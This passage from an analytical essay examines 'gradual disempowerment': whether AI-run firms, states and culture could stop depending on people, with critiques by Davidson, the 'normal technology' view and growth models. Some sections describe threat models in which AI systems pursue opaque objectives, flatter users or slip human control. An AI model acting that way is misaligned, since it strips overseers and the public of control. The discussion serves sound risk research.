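| Replaces its staff with software and robots, and pays them generously to retire | Machines are quicker and cheaper | Working |
| Switches from banks run by people to digital currency | Waiting for a bank wastes time | Keeping the payment records that regulators audit |
| Sells the public plentiful goods at very low prices | Courts that judge firms by their benefit to consumers see no harm | Winning cases against the firm |

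By now the firms form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. By the time people agree that the web is working against them, they depend on it for basic needs and can't shut it down. It keeps using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

Critch tells other versions of the story. In one, software takes over engineering before management. In another, the banks automate themselves, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones. Every version ends the same way, and Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is an everyday example. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will hurry to catch up. Keeping one person away from the restaurant may be harder than persuading the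 whole group to eat elsewhere, and Critch likewise thinks correcting or closing a single AI company would not be enough.

Land described capitalism as a circuit with nothing to regulate it. In Critch's story, competition regulates the system by keeping firms automated. A firm that brings back human managers becomes slower, loses business and has to automate again.

The early steps are easy to believe, but the last is harder. Competition doesn't explain why firms that supply the public with plentiful cheap goods would go on to ruin its drinking water. Critch therefore adds the premise that the firms' software pursues opaque objectives left over from its training, which its owners never fully specified. Without this premise, the owners could simply tell the software not to ruin the water.

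### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from firms to states and culture in January 2025. They observe that all three give people much of what they want, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence the more important reason, and think it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

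In March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing at crowds and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government whose police and troops were machines would not face the danger of such a mutiny. It could also use AI surveillance to break up protests before they grew.

In the economy, expecting automation can speed it up. A student who expects software to do all translation won't spend five years learning Hungarian, and with fewer translators, publishers have more reason to buy the software. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while machines take over some tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do them all. Rising wages early on would therefore be weak evidence that the worry was mistaken.

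Culture has depended on people too, because customs and beliefs need someone to hold them. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, relied on converts and adopted children, and dwindled from several thousand members to a handful. An ideology that AI systems could store and spread would not need living followers, so it could do more harm without dying out. The paper gives as a mild early case "Sydney", a moody, sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, newspapers reported them, and the reports became training data for later models. A short prompt can now bring out the same character in other companies' models. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

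Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative" disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide very little. In "absolute" disempowerment, they can't afford necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### A state that lives on AI firms

Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £80 billion from its citizens' wages and spending and £20 billion from companies. A policy that reduces what citizens earn and spend by a tenth costs the treasury £8 billion, while one that drives away a tenth of company profits costs £2 billion. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work and the proportions have reversed. The same harm to citizens now costs the treasury £2 billion, while driving away a tenth of the AI firms' profits costs £8 billion. Even ministers who have nothing against voters then have a reason to move money from schools to power stations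 for data centres, because schools bring in less revenue than they used to and power stations bring in more.

Citizens can still vote, so they might tax the firms and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only moves the problem from the economy to the state. Workers have power over the state because it depends on their taxes, but if they lived on its payments, they would depend on it instead. The firms can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. If voters then ask the state to protect them from manipulation, it gains power over what they read. And if politicians let AI draft the laws, citizens may need AI to understand them. Each remedy relies on an institution that is also coming to depend less on people.

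The nearest existing cases are "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and need little tax from their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue that governments should tax AI now, before they lose the incentive to look after people. But the paper wrongly includes Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. The Saudi state has spent heavily on subsidies and public jobs for its citizens, who elect no national parliament. Their position resembles relative disempowerment more than absolute. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that a state's earlier institutions matter as well as the source of its money. Norway is only a partial test, however, because it still needs its people for nearly everything except the oil money.

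Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers yet gave them no rights. People are also treated well for other reasons, and many states support those who are too ill to work or fight. Being needed gives people leverage when they are free to withhold what others need. Losing that leverage would be serious, but we can't conclude from history that people would lose every other protection too.

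### A process without a purpose

Land agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that the economy may come to need people less and less. But Land sees capital as escaping, with humanity only its temporary host. Kulveit and colleagues ascribe no purpose to the system. In their account, individuals and institutions follow their own incentives and produce a result that nobody sought. Critch also declines to treat the process as an agent, because he thinks doing so would confuse more than it explains. If incentives produce the outcome, changing the incentives should change the outcome, and people can look for evidence that it does.

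Land welcomes this outcome, while Kulveit and colleagues call it an existential catastrophe that could plausibly end in extinction. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and building AI delegates that represent individual people. They think people can still intervene, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

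Later attempts to formalise the scenario have mostly clarified its terms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents it as a flowchart from capable AI through lost jobs to lost autonomy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have a great deal. A low score describes only the present, and disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of recovering their influence. Neither scheme gives a probability, and the score does not specify how influence is distributed, so a society run by a few people might score as high as one that millions run together.

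### Everyone, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, is the fullest critique of the argument and centres on this gap. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that somebody will still own the machines and collect the income from them. If AI systems earned wages of their own, competition among many copies would push those wages down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. He therefore expects a few people to hold most of the wealth and power, which is a different danger from everyone losing them.

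Kulveit replied that property rights are only as reliable as the state that enforces them, so people who live on investments depend on the state more than people who can also work. He also said that income can be collected in someone's name without that person having much say over it. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office, collects tax in the king's name, but it descends from medieval bodies that raised money kings could spend. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave a similar example in an interview with Wiblin. England's aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

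A participant in the discussion of Davidson's critique objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. In both countries and boardrooms, power that one group lost has so far gone to another group of people. The examples show that a legal title is not enough to keep power, but they don't show that all people can lose it.

Davidson also asks how the few dozen people who control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China could lose out. If their AI systems did what they wanted, truthful AI advisers would warn them that they were about to lose control, and they would have strong reason to prevent it. He adds that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

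Kulveit answered that a government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution, whose nominal head often serves it more than controls it. A co-author suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power followed by the loss of all control over their AI. Each leader who accepted would gain an advantage in the meantime and make it harder for the others to refuse.

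Much depends on how far staying in charge puts an owner behind her rivals. If she tells her AI to make as much money as possible and keeps only the right to decide how to spend it, she loses almost no ground. If she has to understand and approve every decision, her firm will move more slowly. Suppose this cuts its growth from 5% a year to 3%. After fifty years it will be 38% of the size of a rival that started level, and after a hundred years 15%. But if control causes a one-time 10% drop in output and doesn't affect growth, the firm will stay at 90% of its rival's size indefinitely. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether people can trust an AI system without checking its work, and nobody knows that yet.

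Davidson then made the best case he could for the view he was criticising. In it, people prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop offering honest AI because its warnings make them look bad. Governments can't reach an agreement because neither will let the other's AI inspect its own. He found this case "more convincing than I expected", but still guessed that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what people want.

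The two sides disagree partly over what "aligned" means. Kulveit conceded that his argument needs misaligned AI if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity would want on reflection, but he denied this for the more common meaning, doing what the developer wants and approves of. The distinction matters less to people who own no shares and hold no public office, because they would lose influence in both the future Davidson describes and the one Kulveit describes.

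### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios are a new form of technological determinism. In these scenarios, one loss of influence leads to another (positive feedback), but no loss provokes people to resist (negative feedback). He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without noticing or fighting back. People act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened, so the prospect of very powerful AI could set off mass movements and conflict long before the technology arrives. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

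Jedlička identifies a real gap but overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they discuss regulation at some length. They expect regulation to be mostly a stopgap, because the more profit a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that restrain themselves may fall behind countries that don't. Resistance can also backfire, since a strike gives an employer another reason to buy machines.

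Davidson thinks the slow pace would help, since people could study the problem as it developed and use AI to respond. But slow harm also attracts less attention. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines governments around 2049 that rush relief to industries near collapse while people's role in the economy shrinks unnoticed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI chatbots, suggests why the first stage might be hard to see. Workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win while producing work that no longer reflects their human members' values, people will already be losing influence while they still hold the jobs.

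The timing of resistance may therefore matter more than either side acknowledges. The textile workers who campaigned for shorter hours in the 1840s could stop the mills by staying at home. People have the same kind of leverage while firms and governments still need them, but they may lose it if they wait to resist.

Some observers have become more worried. In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), the blogger Fernando Borretti describes going from general optimism about AI to being "extremely concerned". Machines had replaced 99% of the jobs people did in 1790 without causing mass unemployment, and this had reassured him. Davidson's view changed less. After one of the paper's authors objected that he had set too high a standard, he softened his summary and agreed that economic competition could make people favour handing power to AI even if they had not yet lost their wealth.

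## The opposing view: people and institutions direct these processes

Jedlička complained that the AI scenarios leave out people's resistance. Other critics go further and argue that only people act, never capital, technology or war. They say that anyone who looks closely at a supposedly unstoppable process will find people deciding where it goes.

### Does capital want anything?

A market has no aims. Bakers want an income and their customers want bread, but nobody has a goal for the market as a whole. A commander can give an army an aim, but when two armies fight, nobody commands both. On this view, people who say that capital "wants" to grow have mistaken a pattern in human behaviour for an agent, much as Marx thought buyers mistake relations between people for properties of goods.

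In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary criticizes a lecture in which the US senator Bernie Sanders warned that automation could destroy 100 million jobs in ten years. Zachary objects that Sanders describes AI as an alien thing with intentions of its own, whereas most scholars of technology think that society shapes it.

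The difference matters because an agent and a pattern respond differently to an obstacle. From 1696 English householders paid a tax that rose with the number of their windows. Many bricked some up, and builders put fewer into new houses. Houses became darker because people were avoiding the tax, though someone who didn't know about it might have thought houses were evolving that way by themselves. When Parliament repealed the tax in 1851, people no longer had a reason to go without daylight. If growth is likewise only the result of what people do under certain rules, different rules might end it.

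People can lose control to something that has no aims, as they did to the influenza of 1918. They can even lose control to something that consists entirely of their own actions. Between about 1400 and 1700, English speakers changed how they pronounced nearly all their long vowels. "Bite", for example, used to sound much like "beet". Nobody planned this, and it's hard to see how any king or schoolmaster could have stopped it.

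The objection therefore counts against Land, whose argument requires capital itself to have a purpose. It hardly affects Critch or Kulveit and colleagues, who never claimed that the process has one. Selection among firms can still produce change in a steady direction without any purpose, but only while what firms need to do to survive stays the same.

### Who made missiles accurate?

The historical argument rests on finding the people behind particular machines. In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist MacKenzie (1993) examined American intercontinental missiles, a technology that seemed to improve by itself. The first missiles missed their targets by kilometres, and those of the 1980s by about a hundred metres.

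Most of these missiles steered by inertial guidance, which needs no outside signal. Gyroscopes hold a small platform steady inside the missile, accelerometers measure changes in speed, and a computer uses the measurements to work out the missile's position and when to cut the engine. Small measurement errors grow into larger position errors during the flight. If an accelerometer is wrong by one ten-thousandth of the force of gravity during three minutes of powered flight, the missile's speed will be off by about 18 centimetres a second. After half an hour of coasting, it will land about 300 metres from its target.

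Missing by 300 metres makes no difference when a missile is aimed at a city. Against a concrete silo, halving the miss distance does as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful, by a common rule of thumb. The US Air Force wanted to destroy military targets, so it paid for accuracy, and Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT supplied it. The Navy meant its submarine missiles for cities and opposed better accuracy, according to a review from the American Physical Society (1994). But the Navy also wanted longer range, and the same error in direction doubles the miss when the distance doubles, so it had to buy better guidance just to keep accuracy constant.

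MacKenzie concluded that missile guidance had no natural path of development. Radio, star sightings and satellites competed with inertial systems, and engineers disagreed about how to build a gyroscope. Airlines, which began to buy inertial navigators around 1970, accepted an error of roughly one nautical mile per hour of flight, and their suppliers then concentrated on cost and reliability. In a passage that Beauman (2020) reproduces, MacKenzie compares nuclear politics to office politics, which outsiders find "intricate, devious, and boring", and he thought that determinism was easier to remember.

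This is good evidence that people could have built less accurate missiles, but weaker evidence that anyone was in charge, because office politics can produce a result that nobody involved wanted. The Navy got more sophisticated guidance despite its objections to accuracy. Draper's laboratory had a guidance system ready for the Air Force's MX missile before anyone had decided to develop the missile. This resembles Winner's "reverse adaptation", where the means come first and people find ends to fit them.

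### Who automated the machine shop?

*Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a history first published in 1984, makes a similar argument about machine tools, which cut metal into parts. Engineers had several ways to automate these tools after the Second World War. In record-playback, which General Electric developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, a programmer described the part mathematically and converted the description into commands for the cutter. Record-playback needed a skilled machinist for each new type of part, while numerical control moved much of his work to an office.

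According to *Social Choice in Machine Design*, a set of teaching notes on the book, the Air Force and MIT worked on numerical control from 1949 to 1959. The military spent $62 million on development alone, and the machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. Noble argues that the Air Force, not cost-conscious manufacturers, created the market for them, and that managers rejected equally promising methods because those methods left skilled workers in control of production. If he is right, numerical control succeeded through military funding rather than market competition.

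Noble's critics doubt that the methods were equally capable. A recording can repeat only what a machinist is able to do, and the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with curves that were very hard to cut by hand. EBSCO attributes the outcome both to numerical control's ability to automate general-purpose machine tools and to the greater control it gave managers. A specialist in numerical control wrote to The New York Review of Books that Noble's argument doesn't work for the industry he chose. The managers' wish for control probably influenced the outcome, but it need not have been the only cause.

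Noble describes technology as "an evolving range of possibilities from which people choose". But in the case he studied, officers, engineers and managers made the choices, and the machinists had little say. Every option under consideration was a kind of automation. The history shows that people shaped how factories automated, but not that they could have decided against automating.

### Momentum

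Thomas Hughes, the historian of electricity whose work Dafoe drew on, took a position between these historians and the determinists. He thought people can easily redirect a large technical system when it is young, because few have invested in it. As it grows, it comes to include factories, trained engineers, laws and customers who depend on it. Hughes called the resulting resistance to change "momentum".

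One of his examples was the German chemical firm BASF, which learned to make ammonia at very high pressure shortly before the First World War and built huge plants during the war to supply explosives. After the war, the firm had expensive equipment and engineers who knew high-pressure chemistry, so it looked for other uses for both. It made methanol first and then petrol from coal. The petrol cost too much to compete with imported oil, and in December 1933 the firm's successor, IG Farben, obtained a guaranteed price for it from Hitler's government.

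Japan's electricity supply shows how much the timing of a choice can matter. In the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, while Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. At the time, either city could have switched for the price of a few machines. The country still has two incompatible grids, and after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 the west could send the east only a small part of the power it needed.

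A system with momentum isn't autonomous, since people can still redirect it if they are willing to make the necessary sacrifices. But those sacrifices grow during the same years in which people learn how the system affects them.

Dafoe replies to these historians that choices show up in studies of one machine over a few decades, while the pressure he describes works on whole societies over centuries. Winner had a different complaint, in an essay that Zachary quotes. He granted that such histories help reconstruct choices people have already made, but found their methods "distinctly impotent" for questions that are still open.

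### Who benefits if no one can stop it?

Noble also thought that determinism protects the people who make the decisions. He wrote that it has long supported capitalism by "lending to domination the sanction of destiny". An owner who can say technology made a layoff necessary doesn't have to defend it as a choice.

In 1837, for example, the economist Nassau Senior argued that cotton mills earned their whole net profit in the last hour of the working day, and that a shorter day would therefore ruin them. Mill owners could use this argument to oppose limits on working hours. Parliament limited mill hours in 1847 anyway, and the industry kept growing.

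Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* similarly argues that the AI industry has set the terms of today's debate, and that people hear technical progress described almost as a law of nature. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a more careful version of the reasoning that such critics attack. He writes that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done elegantly, but that without a coordinated global slowdown the technology continues to develop at breakneck speed.

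Clark's reasoning fits the two-rival game, in which neither rival can stop the build-up alone but both can stop it together. A company that gives this reason for continuing can also ask for rules that bind both it and its competitors, and outsiders can check whether it does.

The political argument can't settle whether the process is beyond control, because a convenient claim may still be true. Not everyone who talks this way profits from it, either. Prospect begins with Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher who resigned from Anthropic because he thought it was gambling with people's lives. Zachary accuses Sanders of determinism, but Sanders wants to respond with higher taxes on the wealthy and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay.

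A sincere belief that a race is under way can still help to start one. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb was possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. The United States built the bomb to have it before Germany did. Zachary points out that the Germans never made a sustained effort to build one. The danger remains, because the people who decide on weapons tend to think this way. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and political leaders often regard technology as transformative.

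### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known current form of the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will arrive over decades, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that AI does not determine its own future. The word doesn't imply that AI is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

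"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a better AI model changes little by itself. Somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The gains came nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, once owners had redesigned their factories around the production line. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

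Those figures are now old, but Narayanan made the same case in July 2026 in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He said that the reorganisation of work had not really begun even in software, where people adopted AI early. He estimated that writing and debugging code is perhaps a third of a software engineer's job, and that most of the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI makes that third ten times faster, the whole job still takes 70% as long as before. Even if AI did that third instantly, an engineer would finish only 50% more work in the same time. Both figures hold only if AI doesn't speed up the other two-thirds.

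Institutions still have to use the time that slow change gives them. Narayanan and Kapoor favor the methods that engineers already use for dangerous machinery. Inspectors can audit an AI system before its release, monitors can call in a person when it behaves oddly, and a circuit breaker can stop it at a set limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of such work. They don't want a person to approve every decision the system makes, because they accept that the person would either approve decisions without checking them or lose out to a less safe competitor. Critch makes a similar point about firms that bring back human managers.

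They also expect markets to help, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. In self-driving cars, for example, Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. They acknowledge that competition had the opposite effect in social media, where TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Regulators acted slowly, partly because it is much harder to trace a harm to an algorithm than a crash to a car. They leave military AI out of their analysis, but the sociologist Anthony King makes a similar case about armies.

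Firms' commercial reason to keep people in charge depends on AI remaining unreliable. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks might succeed at the same ones every time, so a firm could hand those over, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them. Narayanan reported in his July talk that models had become far more accurate over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. If reliability catches up, the commercial reason weakens, and human control will depend more on law.

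Narayanan has shifted his position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, he and Kapoor wrote that AI research was nowhere close to it. In July 2026 he asked his audience to suppose that a company achieved it within a year, and said his framework holds "unless and until" some such break makes the future unlike the past. He still doubted that self-improvement would bring sudden change, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new medicine, for instance, needs clinical trials that often take ten to fifteen years. This argument is stronger for medicine than for tasks such as making software run faster, where a computer can check the result.

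The essay also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools, including AI, and not just on biology. They had already conceded that it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience, which makes it harder to say what result would prove the predictions wrong.

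Thompson (2026), another critic, agrees in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI has affected jobs slowly, but he questions whether it is a normal technology. He thinks it poses dangers that its own developers can't foresee, and that these justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They conceded that AI's slow spread gives no protection against attackers, who don't have to wait for any organisation to adopt it. But they argued that restricting models would gain only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up. They would rather strengthen the defences of hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

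They also admitted that this requires ordinary policymaking, which the US government does badly. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that people on both sides wanted, such as audits and transparency rules. This is awkward for the view that institutions remain in charge, though it describes neglect that people could correct.

Several critics object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the original essay is popular because people would like it to be true. The writer Audrey Watters objects from the other side. In a November 2026 talk, published as *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, she rejects the word as a rhetorical move. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points to an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe a future where chief executives leave most or all of their big decisions to AI.

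That future is hard to reconcile with what he said in Seoul, where he compared knowledge workers to crane operators, who let the machine do the lifting but stay in control. A crane operator can see where the load is, but an executive who can't judge the advice she receives would have little basis for deciding when to reject it, even if she keeps the right to do so.

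## Can an economy run and grow without people?

Narayanan's crane operators keep their jobs because a crane can't run a building site by itself. An economy without people would have no such jobs, so its machines would have to do every task in making and repairing machines, and build them faster than they wear out. Firms would have to buy what households no longer bought, and the income from machines would have to pay for new ones. Economists' growth models turn these requirements into conditions that people can check.

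### Why capital alone runs out of steam

Many of these models start from one equation:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is a year's output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is productivity. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much capital contributes. If α is one-third, doubling the capital without adding workers raises output by only 26%, because the same people are working with twice as many machines.

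Suppose A and L are both 1, capital wears out at 5% a year and people invest 20% of output. When capital reaches 8 units, output is 2, and investment and wear are both 0.4, so the economy stops growing. If people invested all output instead, capital would rise to about 89 units and output to about 4.5. Growth would then stop again, because repairs would absorb all output. No saving rate can sustain growth while labour and productivity are fixed.

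*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) starts from a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which α reflects the share of tasks that machines do. In the long run, output per person grows at g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of total factor productivity, A. If A improves by 1% a year, output per person grows by 1.5% a year with a third of tasks automated, 2% with half, and 10% with nine-tenths. As α approaches 1, the growth rate in the formula rises without limit.

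### When machines do all the labour

At α = 1, labour drops out and the equation becomes Y = AK. Twice as many machines now produce twice as much. If the economy reinvests a share s of output and capital wears out at rate δ, capital grows at the rate sA − δ.

Suppose δ is 5% and A is 0.4, so that £100 of machinery produces £40 of output a year. These figures are close to those in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which models the present American economy with capital worth two and a half years' output, investment of 20% and depreciation of 5%.

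| Share of output reinvested | Yearly growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0% | never |
| 20% | 3% | 23 years |
| 50% | 15% | 5 years |
| 100% | 35% | 2.3 years |

In the bottom row people consume nothing at all, and the economy grows fastest.

But full automation doesn't guarantee growth. The figure of 0.4 comes from an economy in which people do much of the work. If replacing them meant doubling the machinery, £100 of machinery would produce only £20, and an economy that reinvested 20% of its output would shrink by 1% a year. Growth also depends on how long machines last. If they lost 20% of their value each year instead of 5%, as computer chips easily can, an economy with A at 0.4 would have to reinvest more than half its output to grow.

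People today consume most of what they earn, but they might reinvest half if the economy grew much faster. Hanson (1998) argues in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that human impatience limits the return on investment in the slow growth we are used to, while in a faster mode only the world's wealth would limit how much people invest. At a return of 35% a year, £1,000 becomes about £20,000 in ten years, so most owners would willingly wait to spend it.

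### Who would buy the output?

In the growth models, capital doesn't need people to buy what it makes, because investment also counts as demand. A firm that sells a robot earns the same money whether the buyer is a family or a mining company. This contradicts Krašovec's critics, who told him that capital does need human buyers.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such an economy in a paper published in 1937. He described production as a list of processes, each of which turns some goods into others. For example, suppose an economy starts the year with 100 robots and 100 tonnes of steel, all of which it uses up:

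- A steelworks uses 50 robots and 20 tonnes of steel to make 120 tonnes of steel.
- A robot factory uses 50 robots and 80 tonnes of steel to make 120 robots.

Both stocks have grown by 20% and can do so again next year, with the steelworks and the factory as each other's only customers. If people take 10 robots and 10 tonnes of steel for their own use each year, growth in the first year falls to 10%. Von Neumann's economy included workers, but he counted their food and other necessities as inputs, like fuel. He assumed that owners reinvested everything else and that labour and natural resources could expand without limit.

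This answers the objection that an economy's accounts can't balance without consumers, but it doesn't explain why anyone would place the orders. Scott Alexander had the same doubt about his mining robots. The models assume that firms invest whatever the economy saves.

Households also matter to automation because their savings help pay for it. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation could continue without workers' savings. Suppose total income is £100 billion and further automation needs £18 billion of investment a year. Workers earn £60 billion and save 5% of it, or £3 billion. The owners of machines and AI earn £40 billion and save 40%, or £16 billion, which is £2 billion less than the investment needed. If £10 billion of income moves from workers to owners, the owners save £20 billion and can fund the investment themselves.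 Edhan and Hellman call this point "automation breakaway".

Breakaway can happen while the economy is getting poorer. If total income fell to £95 billion but owners received £50 billion of it, they would still save £20 billion. Breakaway can also reverse, because owners' savings would again fall short if the next stage of automation cost £21 billion. In the model, investors may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because they expect wages to shrink. After breakaway, automation would no longer need workers' savings, but it would still depend on the decisions of its owners, who are people.

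### Firms that pay nobody

Selection might supply the missing motive to keep investing. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines highly intelligent machines running firms in a world where governments interfere with markets as little as possible. Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, assumes that the machines have no technical faults and do exactly what the market rewards. He argues that firms grow mainly out of the earnings they retain, which he writes roughly as follows, with T for taxes:

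RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − T

F is output, wL is wages, iK is the dividends and interest that go to households, and δK is wear on capital. Wages, dividends, interest and taxes can all benefit people, and all leave a firm less to grow with.

Suppose two fully automated firms both have A at 0.4 and δ at 5%. One pays 20% of its output to people and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 27% a year. The other pays people nothing and grows by 35%. The second firm doubles in size relative to the first about every 11 years. If they start level, the firm that pays people has less than 5% of their combined capital after fifty years. Neither firm needs consumers or a wish to grow, because firms that keep ordering machines come to dominate.

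Pueyo thinks rich people would be no safer than workers, because firms that pay them dividends would be outcompeted by firms that are owned by other firms or have no effective owner. Eventually, almost all demand would come from firms' investment, which he says would serve no purpose.

An obvious objection is that the people whom the first firm supports receive 27% more each year, so they get rich even as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Pueyo answers that if essentials such as food remain scarce, a tiny share of total income may buy very little, which Kulveit and colleagues later called absolute disempowerment. So his conclusion depends on what stays scarce as well as on growth rates.

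It also depends on law, which lets shareholders sue, sell their shares or replace the directors. Pueyo compares a person living off such a firm's profits to a parasite, which he thinks competition would eventually shake off, but a parasite has no legal claim on its host. Berkshire Hathaway paid only one dividend while Warren Buffett ran it, in 1967, and grew enormously by reinvesting. Its shareholders could have voted for payouts, but they overwhelmingly rejected one shareholder's proposal to do so in 2014. British law also requires every company to have at least one human director, so a company can't be entirely without people, although the director might do very little.

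Taxes can remove the advantage of paying nobody. Suppose every firm must give up 20% of its output, either directly to people or to the treasury. Both firms then grow at 27%, so neither gains on the other. A flat 20% tax on top of voluntary payments would instead cut the growth rates to 19% and 27%. The firm that pays nobody would still double in size relative to the other about every 11 years, though people would at least receive an income from the tax.

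Pueyo excludes such measures by assumption, to see what markets would do without them. He also doubts that governments could introduce them later, partly because nobody knows how to write rules for such varied software. That is a good objection to banning particular features of AI, but it is weaker against a tax, because an inspector only has to measure a firm's output. His other worry, that global markets limit what governments can do, is harder to answer. If only one country collected the tax, it would grow at 27% while its neighbours grew at 35%, and selection could then act on countries as it did on firms.

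### The last ten hours

All the fast growth described so far depends on machines doing every necessary task. If machines eliminate 90 hours of a 100-hour job, the job still takes 10 hours, so it is only ten times faster. To make it a hundred times faster, machines would have to eliminate nine of the remaining ten hours.

Aghion and colleagues think this is why two centuries of automation haven't caused runaway growth. Zeira's model implies that growth and capital's share of income should rise as machines take over more tasks, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. So they replace it with a model in which tasks complement each other, and plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. For example, a hospital with instant, free diagnosis would still need somebody to turn patients in their beds.

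The economist William Baumol described how automation affects prices in the 1960s. When machines make cloth cheaper, people buy somewhat more of it but spend a smaller part of their income on it, and a larger part on things like nursing, where productivity has hardly changed. Automation thus raises capital's share of income by giving machines more tasks, but also lowers it by making their products cheaper. If the two effects balance, growth can remain steady even as machines take over nearly all tasks.

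Jones and Tonetti call the hard-to-automate tasks "weak links" and calculate how much they hold back. Suppose machines could do some set of tasks in unlimited amounts, and these tasks account for a share s of GDP. If nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The gains in GDP are:

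| σ | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their main calculations. At that value, an endless supply of thinking would make the economy less than a fifth larger. The gain would be unlimited at a value of 1 or more.

The calculation leaves out that unlimited cognitive work would include unlimited engineering, which could be used to design machines for the remaining tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) makes this point formally. With a fixed set of automated tasks, production may well require both capital and labour. But as data and capital accumulate, firms automate more tasks, until capital does nearly all of them. So even if machines need people today, that is weak evidence that they always will.

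### How long would it take?

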